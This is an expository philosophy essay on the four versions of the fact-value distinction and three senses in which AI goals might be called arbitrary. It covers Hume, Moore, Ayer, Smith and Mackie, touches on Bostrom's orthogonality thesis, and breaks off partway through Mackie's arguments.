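# The fact-value distinction and whether it shows that AI goals are arbitrary

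## What the fact-value distinction says and what "arbitrary" can mean

The fact-value distinction is the claim that descriptive statements, which say how things are, differ in kind from normative statements, which say what is good, right or to be done. Philosophers have argued over it since David Hume in the eighteenth century, and some writers on artificial intelligence now use it as a premise. They argue that facts do not settle values, since two people can agree on every fact and still want opposite things. Intelligence, on their view, is skill in using facts to predict, plan and find the means to a given end. They conclude that learning more and reasoning better will not lead a machine to any particular goal, and that the goals of an intelligent machine are therefore arbitrary.

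The term "fact-value distinction" is used for at least four claims, and "arbitrary" has at least three meanings that matter for goals. Even a short encyclopedia definition, Crisp's *Fact/value distinction* (1998), combines a claim about the world (no state of affairs is a value) with a claim about judgments (to evaluate something is not purely to state a fact). In *The Is/Ought Gap, the Fact/Value Distinction and the Naturalistic Fallacy*, Dodd and Stern-Gillet (1995) complained that decades of familiarity had blurred ideas that philosophers ought to keep separate.

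### Four versions of the distinction

On a hot afternoon, a passer-by sees that a dog is shut in a car with the windows closed and that it is in pain. She also thinks that this is bad and that somebody ought to let the dog out. How do her descriptive thoughts connect with her normative ones?

The logical version of the distinction, usually called the is-ought gap, holds that no set of purely descriptive premises entails a conclusion about what ought to be. For example, "the dog is in pain" does not entail "something bad is happening" without the further premise that pain is bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* discusses this same inference and explains that no plain matter of fact entails that premise either. This gives little reason to doubt the premise, which may be true, even obviously true.

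According to the conceptual version of the distinction, value words do not mean the same as any descriptive words. If "bad" just meant "painful", someone who agreed that a dog was in pain and asked whether that was bad would be as confused as someone who asked whether a triangle has three sides. But a trainer who thinks a little pain is good for a dog is not misusing English, though he may well be wrong.

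The metaphysical version is the stronger claim that there are no value facts. On this view, a full list of what the scene contains would include the temperature, the glass, the dog and its suffering. Badness would be neither a further item nor one of the listed items under another name.

The motivational version, which philosophers call the Humean theory of motivation, holds that beliefs alone never move anyone to act and that some desire is also needed. The passer-by may believe that the dog will die within the hour and that a stone through the window would save it. She will pick up the stone only if she also wants something that using it would achieve, such as keeping the dog alive or making the other shoppers think well of her.

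The most sophisticated argument for the Humean theory relies on direction of fit. A belief aims to fit the world, so if the "dog" turns out to be a stuffed toy, the belief that it is suffering should be given up. A desire aims to make the world fit it, so wanting the dog out of the car isn't a mistake just because the dog is still inside. If no mental state can have both directions of fit, no belief is also a desire. Opponents reply that one state could have both if each direction concerned a different proposition. The state could aim to represent correctly that the dog ought to go free, and also aim to bring it about that the dog goes free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) calls the Humean theory the dominant view but treats the dispute as unresolved, partly because it is unclear whether the question is about concepts or psychology.

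### Realists, expressivists and error theorists

*Moral Realism* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts the main positions on what moral claims are by whether claims such as "leaving the dog there is wrong" purport to report facts and whether any such claims are true.

Moral realists answer yes to both. Realists in the sense that matters for objective norms also hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of a diamond, which is made of carbon whatever people believe about it but is worth $1000 only because of what people think it is worth. For the realist, the wrongness of leaving the dog is like the diamond's being made of carbon, because it doesn't depend on what people think.

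Expressivists answer no to the first question. They think moral claims express attitudes and do not primarily describe facts. A. J. Ayer, an early expressivist, held that "Stealing money is wrong" does the same job as "Stealing money!!" said in a disapproving tone. Later expressivists agree that it is "a fact" that stealing is wrong, but they think saying so is another way to express the same attitude.

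Error theorists think that people who make moral claims are trying to state objective facts, but that there are no such facts. Similarly, an atheist thinks that someone who says "God loves you" is sincerely trying to say something true but fails. Error theorists and expressivists therefore both accept the metaphysical version of the distinction, but for quite different reasons.

A separate dispute is about whether moral judgments necessarily motivate. Motivational internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it; externalism denies this. Suppose a man walks past a dog left in a car, agrees that leaving it there is wrong, and feels no motivation to do anything. An internalist would say that he is insincere or doesn't understand the word "wrong", though weaker versions of internalism also allow that he is depressed or irrational. An externalist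 can accept that he sincerely judges it wrong and still has no motivation to act.

Internalism, the claim that moral judgments always motivate, is easily confused with the Humean theory, the claim that beliefs by themselves never do. If both are correct, moral judgments are not beliefs and so cannot be true or false, which is a problem for realists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this argument to classify positions in the field. Peter Railton avoids the conclusion by denying internalism, John McDowell by denying the Humean theory, and Russ Shafer-Landau by denying both. Michael Smith accepts refined forms of both and remains a realist, because he thinks judgments about right action concern what we would want ourselves to desire if we were fully rational.

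Some evidence comes from neurology, but it has not settled much. In 2003 Adina Roskies pointed to patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain, who reason normally about moral questions yet seem to lack the usual emotional and motivational responses. She took them to be counterexamples to internalism. Critics answered that these patients lack moral concepts, or repeat moral words without meaning them, or are motivated after all. The dispute is then about what counts as a moral judgment, which evidence from brain injuries cannot resolve.

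### How far the four versions come apart

Pigden (1989) argues in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics* that accepting the is-ought gap does not commit anyone to denying value facts or to expressivism. He compares values to hedgehogs. Nobody can validly derive a conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that never mention them, unless the word "hedgehog" makes no difference to the argument, because a valid argument cannot add content that its premises lack. No one infers from this that hedgehogs are unreal or that talk of hedgehogs only expresses feeling, and the is-ought gap gives no better reason to draw either conclusion about values. Expressivism does predict the gap, because no belief entails an attitude, but the general point about validity explains it more simply.

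The logical gap between facts and values does not even show that value words lack descriptive definitions. Pigden's *Hume on Is and Ought* gives the example "Fritz is a bachelor, therefore Fritz has no wife". The conclusion follows from the meaning of "bachelor" rather than from the argument's logical form, since the same form leads from "Obama is a Democrat" to "Obama has no trousers". Once that meaning is added as a premise, the argument is valid by logic alone. Some definition might connect "bad" with "painful" in the same way, and the logical gap would remain. Pigden thinks Hume himself accepted both the gap and a definition of this kind, since Hume defined virtue by what a spectator would approve of.

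The conceptual version allows for value facts. Water is H2O, even though a person can understand both words and still wonder whether it is. Similarly, the badness of the dog's situation could be a natural feature of it, such as the dog's pain, even though "bad" and "painful" differ in meaning. A person can also accept the metaphysical version and reject the conceptual one. An atheist who thinks "wrong" simply means "forbidden by God" defines the word descriptively, but she believes there are no facts about what is wrong because she believes there is no God to forbid anything.

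Railton and Smith are realists who accept the motivational version, and many expressivists accept it too. An error theorist could reject it, holding that moral beliefs, though all false, motivate people without help from any desire.

However, if Pigden is right, the logical version, suitably stated, is provable, so supporters of any other version should accept it too. Accepting it doesn't commit them to anything special about values, because conclusions about hedgehogs can't be derived from premises that aren't about hedgehogs either. Pigden also discusses an "ontological" thesis that, with some plausible assumptions, implies both the logical and conceptual versions. But his thesis is that moral judgments need special non-natural properties to make them true. Denying that there are value facts is a different claim, and the case of the atheist shows that someone can make it without accepting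 the conceptual version.

### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

The argument about machines concerns final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, rather than instrumental goals, which it pursues as means. The passer-by looks for a stone because she believes that it will get the dog out of the car. If she learns that the car is unlocked, she no longer has a reason to look for one. Facts clearly bear on instrumental goals like this. The hard question is whether they bear in any comparable way on her wish that the dog stop suffering.

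Lawyers and philosophers have already had to sort out what "arbitrary" means for software that screens job and loan applicants. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, distinguish decisions that are unpredictable, decisions that no rule or standard constrains, and decisions that are unreasonable. With some changes the same division works for goals:

- A goal is *unconstrained* if intelligence does not rule it out. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, is a claim about this.
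- Goals are *unjustified* if no goal is better supported by reasons than another.
- Goals are *unpredictable* if nothing lets us expect one goal over another.

"Unjustified" can be read in two ways. Creel and Hellman use a modest reading for lenders and employers, on which a decision is arbitrary when it fails to serve the decision-maker's own aims. This reading doesn't work for final goals, because a final goal serves no further aim. Anyone who calls final goals unjustified must mean something stronger, that no reasons favour a goal regardless of what the agent already wants. Realists of most kinds think there are such reasons. Their opponents mostly do not, though an expressivist can still sincerely call one goal better than another.

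The three meanings separate in ordinary cases. Suppose a girl grows up in Turin and becomes a devoted supporter of one of the city's two big football clubs. Her intelligence did not rule out the other club, which also has many intelligent supporters. Suppose also that nothing makes one club more worth supporting than the other. Her goal of seeing her club win is then arbitrary in two of the three senses, but it was predictable. Her parents and grandparents all held season tickets, and any neighbour could have named her club before she was born. Knowing how intelligent she would be would not have helped the neighbour, so a goal can be predictable even when intelligence does not predict it.

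A goal can also be unconstrained without being unjustified. If moral realism is true, and the man who walks past the car has good reason to relieve the dog's suffering whether or not he cares, he might still be brilliant and indifferent. His intelligence would not rule out his indifference, even though there would be good reason against it.

### Twelve questions

The premise has four versions and the conclusion has three readings, so there are twelve arguments rather than one, and each raises its own question.

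| | Unconstrained | Unjustified | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Logical:** no "ought" follows from an "is" | Can an agent know every descriptive truth, make no mistake in logic, and have any final goal? | If deduction from facts cannot support a goal, can anything else? | Does a missing entailment tell us anything about what causes an agent's goals? |
| **Conceptual:** value words differ in meaning from descriptive words | Can an agent understand "good" perfectly and pursue something else? | Can one goal be better than another when no definition makes it so? | Does learning how people use value words make some goals likelier? |
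| **Metaphysical:** there are no value facts | If there were value facts, could a very intelligent agent miss them or ignore them? | If there are none, are all goals on a par? | Would value facts help anyone to forecast what an agent will want? |
| **Motivational:** beliefs alone do not move | Can any desire go with any set of beliefs? | Can there be reasons for or against a desire that no belief produced? | Where do an agent's desires come from, and can an observer trace them? |

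Ten cases, five from philosophy and five about machines, bear on these questions. Hume's *Treatise* is the source of the logical and motivational versions of the distinction, and G. E. Moore gave the conceptual version its modern form. Critics have concentrated on three further questions: whether a promise lets us derive an "ought" from an "is", whether a word like "cruel" can be split into a fact and a value, and whether a man who doesn't mind agony on future Tuesdays is making a mistake or is merely unusual. The paperclip maximizer and the stamp collector are imaginary machines that writers on AI have used to illustrate the argument. Imagining a superintelligence that knows the moral truth tests how much difference moral realism would make. The last two cases, language models and systems that learn values from human choices, already exist, so people can study how their goals came about.

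## Hume's two arguments in the Treatise

David Hume published *A Treatise of Human Nature* in 1739 and 1740. The first two books deal with the understanding and the passions, and the third, on morals, came out nearly two years after them (Mattey, *Notes on Hume's Treatise*). The work contains two arguments that people often confuse. One is psychological and concludes that morality cannot come from reason alone, because reason alone cannot move anyone to act. The other, a single paragraph about inference, does not mention motivation. That paragraph is much easier to quote, so people often credit it with both arguments.

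### The argument from motivation

Hume's word "passion" covers every desire, aversion and emotion, including mild ones. His psychological argument has three premises:

1. Reason alone never produces or prevents a passion or an action.
2. Morality does produce and prevent passions and actions.
3. Something that has such an influence cannot come from something that has none.

So morality does not come from reason alone.

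Hume defends the first premise in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, where he divides reasoning into two kinds and argues that neither can produce a motive by itself. Demonstrative reasoning compares ideas, as arithmetic does. A merchant adds up his account with a customer only because he wants to know what sum will pay his debts. Reasoning from experience discovers causes and effects. It can redirect a desire that somebody already has by showing him what leads to pleasure or pain, but if he is indifferent to both a cause and its effect, learning that one produces the other will not move him. Reason cannot restrain a passion either, because only a contrary impulse could do that, and reason cannot produce one. Hume therefore concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

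This seems to conflict with ordinary experience, since most people have at some time felt reason overcome desire. Hume replies that some passions are calm. Benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children often guide people while producing hardly any feeling, and because reasoning is calm too, people mistake these passions for it. He describes strength of mind as calm passions prevailing over violent ones. This explanation is good, but it makes the first premise hard to test, because Hume can answer any proposed example of reason alone moving a person by saying that a calm passion did it.

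In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume supports the second premise by appealing to common experience. People refrain from some acts because they think them unjust and perform others because they feel obliged to, and teaching morality would be pointless if its rules affected nobody. But the argument works only if moral judgments move people without help from any separate desire, which is close to what internalists claim and externalists deny. Common experience doesn't show this. The belief that a well contains poison also affects what people do, provided they want to stay alive, and nobody infers that reason had no part in discovering the poison. If moral judgments affect people only because most people already want to do right, reason might have discovered moral truths too.

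### The scratched finger

Hume's best-known illustration of the first premise is that it is "not contrary to reason" to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. He thinks reason discovers truth and falsehood, so a thing is contrary to reason only if it misrepresents something. Passions, in his view, don't represent anything. Being angry no more refers to something else than being thirsty or more than five feet tall does.

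Hume allows two loose senses in which people call a passion unreasonable. The passion may rest on a false belief that something exists, as when a child fears a monster under the bed, or the person acting on it may choose means that will not achieve his end. In both cases the judgment is at fault rather than the passion. If Hume longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, and a friend convinces him that it isn't, his longing stops.

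Hume immediately follows the finger example with two less famous ones. He says it is no more contrary to reason to choose his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest uneasiness, or to prefer what he admits is his own lesser good to his greater. The finger remark therefore doesn't defend selfishness. On Hume's account, a prudent man is no more rational than a recklessly generous one, as long as neither has his facts wrong.

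The remark also supports a narrower conclusion than it may seem to. Hume leaves room for moral blame. "Actions may be laudable or blameable; but they cannot be reasonable or unreasonable," he writes in Book 3, so a man who would let the world perish to save his finger can be a monster without having made a mistake. Hume also does not claim that such preferences are common, or that nobody could explain how a man came to have one. He holds that the understanding "can neither justify nor condemn" a passion that involves no false belief. Citing him to show that wanting to destroy the world is as reasonable as wanting to save it is therefore a misreading, because in his view reason justifies neither desire.

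The remark bears most directly on "unconstrained", one of the three meanings of "arbitrary". A person could know every relevant fact, reason faultlessly and still prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Bostrom later made a similar claim about machines.

### The paragraph on "is" and "ought"

Hume writes at the end of the first chapter of Book 3 that in every system of morality he has met, the author starts by establishing that God exists or by making observations about human affairs. Then suddenly every sentence contains an "ought" or an "ought not". Hume argues that since "ought" expresses a new relation, the author should explain "what seems altogether inconceivable", how it can be deduced from entirely different relations. He is convinced that attention to this step would overturn all the "vulgar systems of morality".

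On the standard reading, Hume means that no such deduction is valid. Why he thought this important is less obvious. Pigden recounts in *Snare's Puzzle/Hume's Purpose* that the philosopher Frank Snare, who took the argument from motivation to be Hume's main argument, could not see what the paragraph was supposed to add to it. In *Hume on Is and Ought*, Pigden answers that the chapter is directed against the idea that people could prove moral truths as they prove theorems in geometry. To be provable in this way, a moral truth would have to be self-evident or follow by logic from something self-evident. By the end of the chapter, Hume believes he has ruled out self-evident moral truths, and he uses the paragraph to rule out deriving moral truths from self-evident truths of some other kind, perhaps about God. Pigden adds that Hume had learned the logic he needed from his professor at Edinburgh,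 Colin Drummond, who taught that the conclusion of a valid argument contains no matter that was not already in the premises.

Alasdair MacIntyre rejected the standard reading in his 1959 article "Hume on 'Is' and 'Ought'". Hume wrote that the step from "is" to "ought" seems inconceivable, and MacIntyre took the word "seems" at face value. On his reading, the step seems inconceivable only until somebody explains it, and Hume asks for an explanation and then gives one. MacIntyre thought Hume was objecting to moralists who based duties on religion, and was offering instead a morality based on human needs, interests and desires. His best evidence is the rest of Book 3, where Hume seems to move from facts about people to conclusions about how they should behave. MacIntyre said that if the standard reading were correct, Hume would have been the first person to break "Hume's law". Aimatsu notes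 that this argument has since won some support, but also that philosophers disagree about whether Hume makes normative claims or only describes how people come to make them.

As Pigden reconstructs it, Hume's argument about promises goes from facts about feelings to a duty, as MacIntyre says Hume's arguments do. Hume defines a virtue as a quality that gives a suitably placed spectator a pleasing feeling of approval, and holds that we have an obligation to do an act when its neglect would displease us in a certain way. Such spectators do approve of people who keep their word, and broken promises do displease them. So, other things being equal, people ought to keep their promises. But the argument needs the two definitions as premises, and Pigden reads the is-ought paragraph as ruling out only derivations by logic alone, so the two are consistent.

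Pigden's reading seems the better one, because it makes sense of both Hume's paragraph and his practice. But Pigden thinks Hume's derivation fails because the definitions are false. A well-informed person who took an impartial view, he argues, could still approve of something that was not a virtue.

The is-ought gap no longer depends on Hume's authority, so it matters less what he meant. Elijah Millgram argues that Hume's own arguments depend on a theory of meaning that philosophers can no longer accept, and that this should worry anyone who treats the gap as obvious because Hume said so. But modern logicians have proved versions of the gap without that theory, and attempts to get round it, such as Arthur Prior's disjunction and John Searle's promise, have to be judged on their own logic.

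### The common point of view

Shortly before the paragraph on "is" and "ought", Hume asks the reader to examine a wilful murder and look for the fact that makes it vicious. He says the reader will find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but no vice, until he looks within himself and notices a feeling of disapproval. Hume compares vice to colour and heat, which the science of his day located in the perceiving mind. If he had stopped there, readers might naturally suppose that right and wrong vary from person to person.

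Hume did not think moral feelings vary much. He says they are "so rooted in our constitution and temper" that only disease or madness could destroy them, and that no nation or individual has ever been entirely without them. He traces them to sympathy, the tendency of feelings to pass from one person to another. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, he compares human minds to strings wound to the same tension, so that when one moves, the others do too. He says that if he were present at a terrible operation, the sight of the assistants laying out the bandages and heating the irons would fill him with pity and terror before the surgeon began.

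Sympathy is uneven, though. We feel more for friends than for strangers and more for our own countrymen than for foreigners, yet we give the same approval to the same qualities "in China as in England". Hume raises this as an objection to his own theory. He answers that people correct their feelings much as they correct what they see. A beautiful face gives less pleasure from twenty paces away than from close up, but nobody says it has become less beautiful, because everybody knows how it would look nearby. Similarly, a man may be fonder of his diligent servant than of Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history books, without judging that the servant has the finer character. He knows he would admire Brutus more if he were as close to Brutus as he is to his servant.

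People make such corrections by adopting what Hume calls a "common point of view". They set aside their own interests and judge a person's character by how it affects that person and those who deal with him. They need to do this because they have to talk to one another. If everyone praised and blamed only from his own position, people would continually contradict one another, and each would contradict himself whenever his circumstances changed.

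So Hume's theory allows for moral mistakes. A merchant who calls an honest competitor a scoundrel for taking his customers has not taken up the common point of view, and his neighbours can tell him so. The correction may not change how he feels or acts. Hume notes that a badly planned house can displease him on the owner's behalf even though he would not give a shilling towards rebuilding it. But the standard is public and fairly stable, and anyone who knows what people are like can predict most of what they will approve of by it, so on Hume's account human values are not a matter of individual whim.

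### Minds without human nature

This depends on facts about people, who share feelings by sympathy and have to live and talk together. A mind without sympathy could still learn what people approve of from the common point of view, as a colour-blind printer can learn which inks his customers call red. But on Hume's theory, we have no reason to expect that knowledge to motivate it.

Hume came close to discussing such minds, because his opponents held that the laws of right and wrong bind every rational being, including God. He replied that it is "one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it". A philosopher who believes in such laws must therefore not only describe them but also prove that they necessarily influence the will of every well-disposed mind, even if the minds differ in other respects to an "immense and infinite" degree. Hume thought such a proof impossible, because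 the influence of a moral truth on a will would be a case of cause and effect, and we learn about causes and effects only from experience.

This reply doesn't support the claim that a strange mind would have random goals. If we can learn only from experience what moves a mind, then we don't know what moves a new kind of mind before anyone has observed one, but it doesn't follow that anything might move it. Its goals would come from its own constitution, and people who knew how it acquired that constitution might be able to forecast them. If a powerful mind were indifferent to suffering, its character would be harmful to those around it, and from the common point of view people could rightly condemn that as a vice. But if Hume is right, they could not show such a mind that, in being indifferent, it had overlooked a fact or reasoned badly.

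### The Humean theory of motivation today

Hume's claim that passions represent nothing is hard to accept, since people are usually angry at somebody about something. Michael Smith, the best-known modern defender of the Humean theory, does without it. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), Smith relies on direction of fit, but defines it by what beliefs and desires tend to do rather than by what they aim at. According to the definition that Bromwich quotes from him, a belief tends to disappear when the person perceives that things are otherwise, while a desire tends to persist and disposes the person to change them. With this definition the argument is short:

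1. To have a reason that actually motivates you is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that disposes you to make the world fit it.
3. A state of that kind is a desire.

So every motivating reason includes a desire.

The definition may not keep beliefs and desires apart, because desires can also vanish when the facts are against them, as when a singer who fails every audition gradually stops wanting to be on the stage. The definition also requires very little for something to count as a desire. May discusses Warren Quinn's case of a man who turns on every radio he believes is off. The man does not want to hear music or news. He has a disposition to make the world a certain way, so he has a desire by Smith's definition, but it does not help make sense of what he does. A fairly simple machine could also have desires by this definition.

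A bigger difficulty is that the argument, even if sound, shows only that anyone who acts for a reason has a desire. It leaves open whether a belief produced that desire. Philip Pettit replied the same year, in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), that Smith had missed the central issue between the two sides and had not settled it in the Humeans' favour.

John McDowell's view shows how a way of seeing a situation might produce a desire. Suppose two people hear a colleague say he is fine, a week after his father's funeral. One goes home. The other sees that the colleague should not be alone and stays to talk. A Humean will say that they hold much the same beliefs, but the second has a kind desire that the first lacks. McDowell would say that they see the situation differently, and that the person who went home failed to understand something about it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia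 of Philosophy describes this position, a virtuous person's full conception of the situation is informed by a wider understanding of how to live, and anyone who had that conception would be moved to act as she does.

Humeans object that if beliefs alone could motivate people, those with the same beliefs would be motivated alike, and plainly they are not. McDowell can answer that people who remain unmoved do not share the virtuous person's beliefs. This dispute is hard to settle, because the best evidence that someone sees a situation as the virtuous person does is that they respond in the same way. Even if McDowell is right, final goals would not follow from intelligence in the sense of skill at prediction and planning. The person who went home might have been able to predict exactly what his colleague would do that evening. But indifference like his would involve a failure of understanding,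 which Hume denied.

### Smith's moral problem, thirty years on

Smith had already stated a wider puzzle in his part of *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), by Smith, Lewis and Johnston, and he made it the subject of his book *The Moral Problem* (1994). The puzzle is that internalism and the Humean theory together seem to imply that moral judgments are not beliefs. Smith tried to keep both theories and still treat moral judgments as beliefs. In his view, to believe that an act is desirable is, roughly, to believe that you would want it done if your desires were immune to reasoned criticism. If you believe this and still don't want it done, your attitudes are incoherent, so a coherent person who has the belief will also have the desire.

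Hume thought a desire could be criticised as unreasonable only if it rested on a false belief or led someone to choose useless means. Smith goes well beyond this in *The Moral Problem*, arguing that even final goals, which he calls intrinsic desires, are open to criticism if they are not suitably general or do not form a coherent and unified set. But two people could meet these standards and still want very different things. Smith called such desires arbitrary and added that a desire escapes criticism only if everyone whose desires met the other standards would come to share it.

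"Everyone" had to include every possible being. Smith (2024) explains why in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*. Even if everybody who actually exists wanted only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible, their agreement would be an accident, because there could have been a world whose inhabitants all wanted something else. Hume's common point of view doesn't meet this requirement, since it secures agreement only among creatures who happen to be made like us.

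Smith now concedes that the book gave no good argument that such agreement would come about. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon (based on Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon), who each revise their views until they form a coherent whole. Each considers the other's premises and finds what he thinks are good grounds for rejecting them. One ends up a utilitarian and the other a contractualist, and their desires differ accordingly. Smith can't say which of them reasoned from bad premises unless he already knows which things are desirable, but he was relying on agreement to establish that anything is desirable. In the book he had tried to blame such disagreements on group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he could not define either without the same circularity. He writes that it is no surprise that some readers think the book's arguments lead to error theory.

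Smith has since tried a different argument, which starts from what an agent is. He thinks "agent" is a kind with its own standard, just as "parasite" is, since a good parasite is one that succeeds in feeding off its host. Agents form beliefs about how to satisfy their desires and act on those beliefs. Smith ranks agents from best to worst, and the best, ideal agents, reliably do whatever they have reason to do. He hopes to derive moral requirements that apply to all possible reflective agents from facts of this sort, without any moral assumptions. That would come close to proving a law for every rational mind, which Hume said nobody could do.

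The parasite example suggests a reason for doubt. A tapeworm that feeds badly is a bad parasite, but it does not follow that it has any reason to do better. Someone whom Smith ranks low as an agent might likewise ask why he should mind. Smith's ranking also includes agents that fall far short of the ideal. He counts magpies and great white sharks as agents, with goals but no reasons that could justify or condemn what they do. If Smith is right, a reflective agent that planned superbly and cared about nobody would be defective and would have reason to want something else. But such an agent could exist, and better planning would not by itself make it care about anyone.

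## Moore's open question and the dispute over objective values

Hume defined virtue by the approval of a suitably placed spectator. G. E. Moore thought no definition of this kind could be right, and the argument he published in 1903 is still the standard case for the conceptual version of the fact-value distinction. But Moore also held that goodness is objective, and that good things would be good whatever anyone felt about them.

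### The open question argument

Moore (1903), in *Principia Ethica*, argued against philosophers who had defined "good" in terms of something else, such as pleasure. With "pleasant" as the example, his argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that "good" means the same as "pleasant".
2. Then anyone who knows that something is pleasant and still asks whether it is good does not understand the words. It would be like knowing that a man is a bachelor and asking whether he is married.
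3. But people who understand both words perfectly can know that something is pleasant and still ask whether it is good. A man might ask this about the pleasure he takes in a rival's failure.
4. So "good" does not mean the same as "pleasant".

Philosophers call the question in step 3 open because the meanings of the words do not settle it. Moore thought that readers could repeat the experiment with any other definition and get the same result. His main example was "what we desire to desire". If "good" meant that, then asking whether it is good to desire to desire a thing would mean asking whether we desire to desire to desire to desire it. Moore objects that "we have not before our minds anything so complicated". He allows that everything we desire to desire may be good, but denies that "good" and "what we desire to desire" express the same notion.

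Moore concluded that "good" stands for something simple that nobody can define. But he did define "ought", as what will produce the most good possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) recounts that Bertrand Russell used Moore's own argument against this definition. People who say that we ought to do what produces the most good do not mean merely that what produces the most good produces the most good. Moore soon gave up the definition.

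Moore's gap is between two kinds of fact. Science studies natural facts, such as which things are pleasant. Facts about what is good are not natural, in his view, but they are just as objective. He compared goodness to numbers, which have "being" although they do not exist as tables do. To find out whether something was good in itself, he asked whether a universe that contained only that thing would be good. He thought it obvious that the greatest goods were personal love and the appreciation of beauty, though he did not think moral intuition infallible. Anyone who cites Moore's argument as evidence that values are subjective is therefore using it to support a view he rejected.

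William Frankena objected in 1939 that the argument begs the question, because a philosopher who thinks "good" means "pleasant" will also think that the question in step 3 is closed, whatever other people think. Moore could answer that "pleasure is good" looks nothing like "pleasure is pleasure". But a correct definition can teach something even to people who have used the word all their lives. Most children can pick out circles long before they learn that every point on a circle is the same distance from its centre. W. D. Ross answered that a correct definition comes to look trivial once we accept it, whereas "pleasure is good" never looks like a mere explanation of the word "good", however long we reflect on it. This is convincing for "pleasant", but less convincing for a long and complicated definition that nobody has thought of yet, since nobody has reflected on it.

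### Emotivism

A generation later, Ayer's *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) used the same test but reached the opposite conclusion about whether goodness is objective. Ayer observed that a person can say without contradiction that some pleasant things are not good, or that some acts most people approve of are not right. He therefore agreed with Moore that moral words have no descriptive definition. But he rejected Moore's objective goodness because a moral claim can seem certain to one person and false to another, and no observation could settle the disagreement. Ayer held that a statement has meaning only if it is true by definition or can be tested by experience. He concluded that moral concepts have no definition because they are "mere pseudo-concepts", which express feeling and add nothing to what a sentence states.

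This early form of expressivism, called emotivism, holds that moral claims express feelings without reporting them, just as a yawn can express boredom without stating that the person is bored. Moore had a good argument against the view that moral claims report feelings. If "thrift is a virtue" means "I approve of thrift", then a man who says it and a neighbour who calls thrift a vice may both be speaking truly, so they do not disagree. Ayer admitted that on his theory they do not contradict each other either, since neither says anything true or false. He replied that people never really argue about values. In his view, they argue about motives, consequences and circumstances, hoping that agreement on the facts will bring agreement in attitude, and they "resort to mere abuse" when that fails.

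Charles Stevenson, an American emotivist, had a better answer. A couple who agree on every fact about a concert and a film can still disagree about which to go to together, because they cannot both get what they want. Stevenson thought moral judgments conflict in this way without being true or false. Late in life, Moore conceded that this view had as good a claim to be true as his own, but he soon withdrew the concession and said he could not imagine what had induced him to make it.

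Ayer's test of meaning no longer gives much support to emotivism, because the test seems to fail by its own standard. It is not true by definition, and experience could not confirm it. Later expressivists instead explained the open question by internalism, the view that calling something good commits the speaker to some motivation to pursue it. If that is right, and descriptive words such as "pleasant" carry no such commitment, then no descriptive word can mean the same as "good". Moore never relied on this argument. He wrote that we "hardly ever" think a thing good without having some attitude of will towards it, which allows exceptions.

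Expressivists also have trouble explaining sentences that use moral words without expressing an attitude. Someone who says "If stealing is wrong, then paying a thief is wrong" may not disapprove of stealing at all. Yet this sentence and "Stealing is wrong" together entail that paying a thief is wrong, and it is hard to see how they could if "wrong" expresses disapproval in the second sentence but means something else in the first. Philosophers call this the Frege-Geach objection, and some expressivists have developed elaborate theories of meaning to answer it.

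Social scientists had already taken up the distinction separately. The German sociologist Max Weber argued in a 1904 essay on objectivity that an empirical science can establish which means would achieve a person's end, what he would give up by using them, and whether his aims are consistent, but not what he should do. An economist might show that a tariff would raise the price of bread, but could not show by economics alone that the government should not impose it. Weber accepted that scholars' values influence which questions they study, and he thought that choosing between ultimate values was one of the most serious choices a person makes.

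### Mackie's two arguments

J. L. Mackie, usually classed as an error theorist, agreed with Moore on what moral claims mean and with Ayer on whether there are objective values. R. M. Hare, an Oxford expressivist, had doubted whether the existence of objective values was a real question. Hare imagined one world with values built into its fabric and another from which those values have vanished. The people in both go on caring about exactly the same things, and he could see no difference between the two worlds. Mackie, in *Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), replied that the difference would show when people's concerns changed. In a world with objective values, a person could acquire a new concern "merely by finding something out", while in the other world the person's feelings would also have to develop in a new way.

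Mackie's argument from disagreement, which he called the argument from relativity, starts from how much moral codes vary between societies. If these codes were perceptions of objective values, most societies would have to be perceiving them very badly. He thought it more likely that the codes reflect ways of life. Philosophy Level's *Mackie's Argument from Relativity* illustrates this with monogamy, which people approve of because they grew up in a monogamous society, not because anyone discovered that it was good.

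Realists have two replies and often use both, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism* notes. The first is that people disagree less about basic principles than they seem to. Two peoples may treat their dead differently because they hold different beliefs about the afterlife, while agreeing that the living should honour the dead. The second is that deep disagreement may be explained by something other than the absence of moral facts. Slave owners, for example, had an obvious motive for believing that slavery was permissible. These replies considerably weaken Mackie's argument, but they work less well for Smith's two imaginary philosophers, the utilitarian and the contractualist, because neither is biased or ignorant. Agreement would not prove realism either. Mackie points out that values everybody shared would be intersubjective, and they might still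 rest only on a common human nature like the one Hume described.

Mackie's more famous argument is that objective values would be "queer", by which he meant very strange. Harvard University's *Mackie's Argument from Queerness for Nihilism* (2018), a set of lecture notes, compares it with the case against phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought was stored in everything that burns. Nothing is stored in all flammable things and released when they burn, so there is no phlogiston. On the usual interpretation, Mackie argued in the same way about morality:

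1. If there were moral values, they would have to be objectively prescriptive.
2. Nothing in the world is objectively prescriptive.
3. So there are no moral values.

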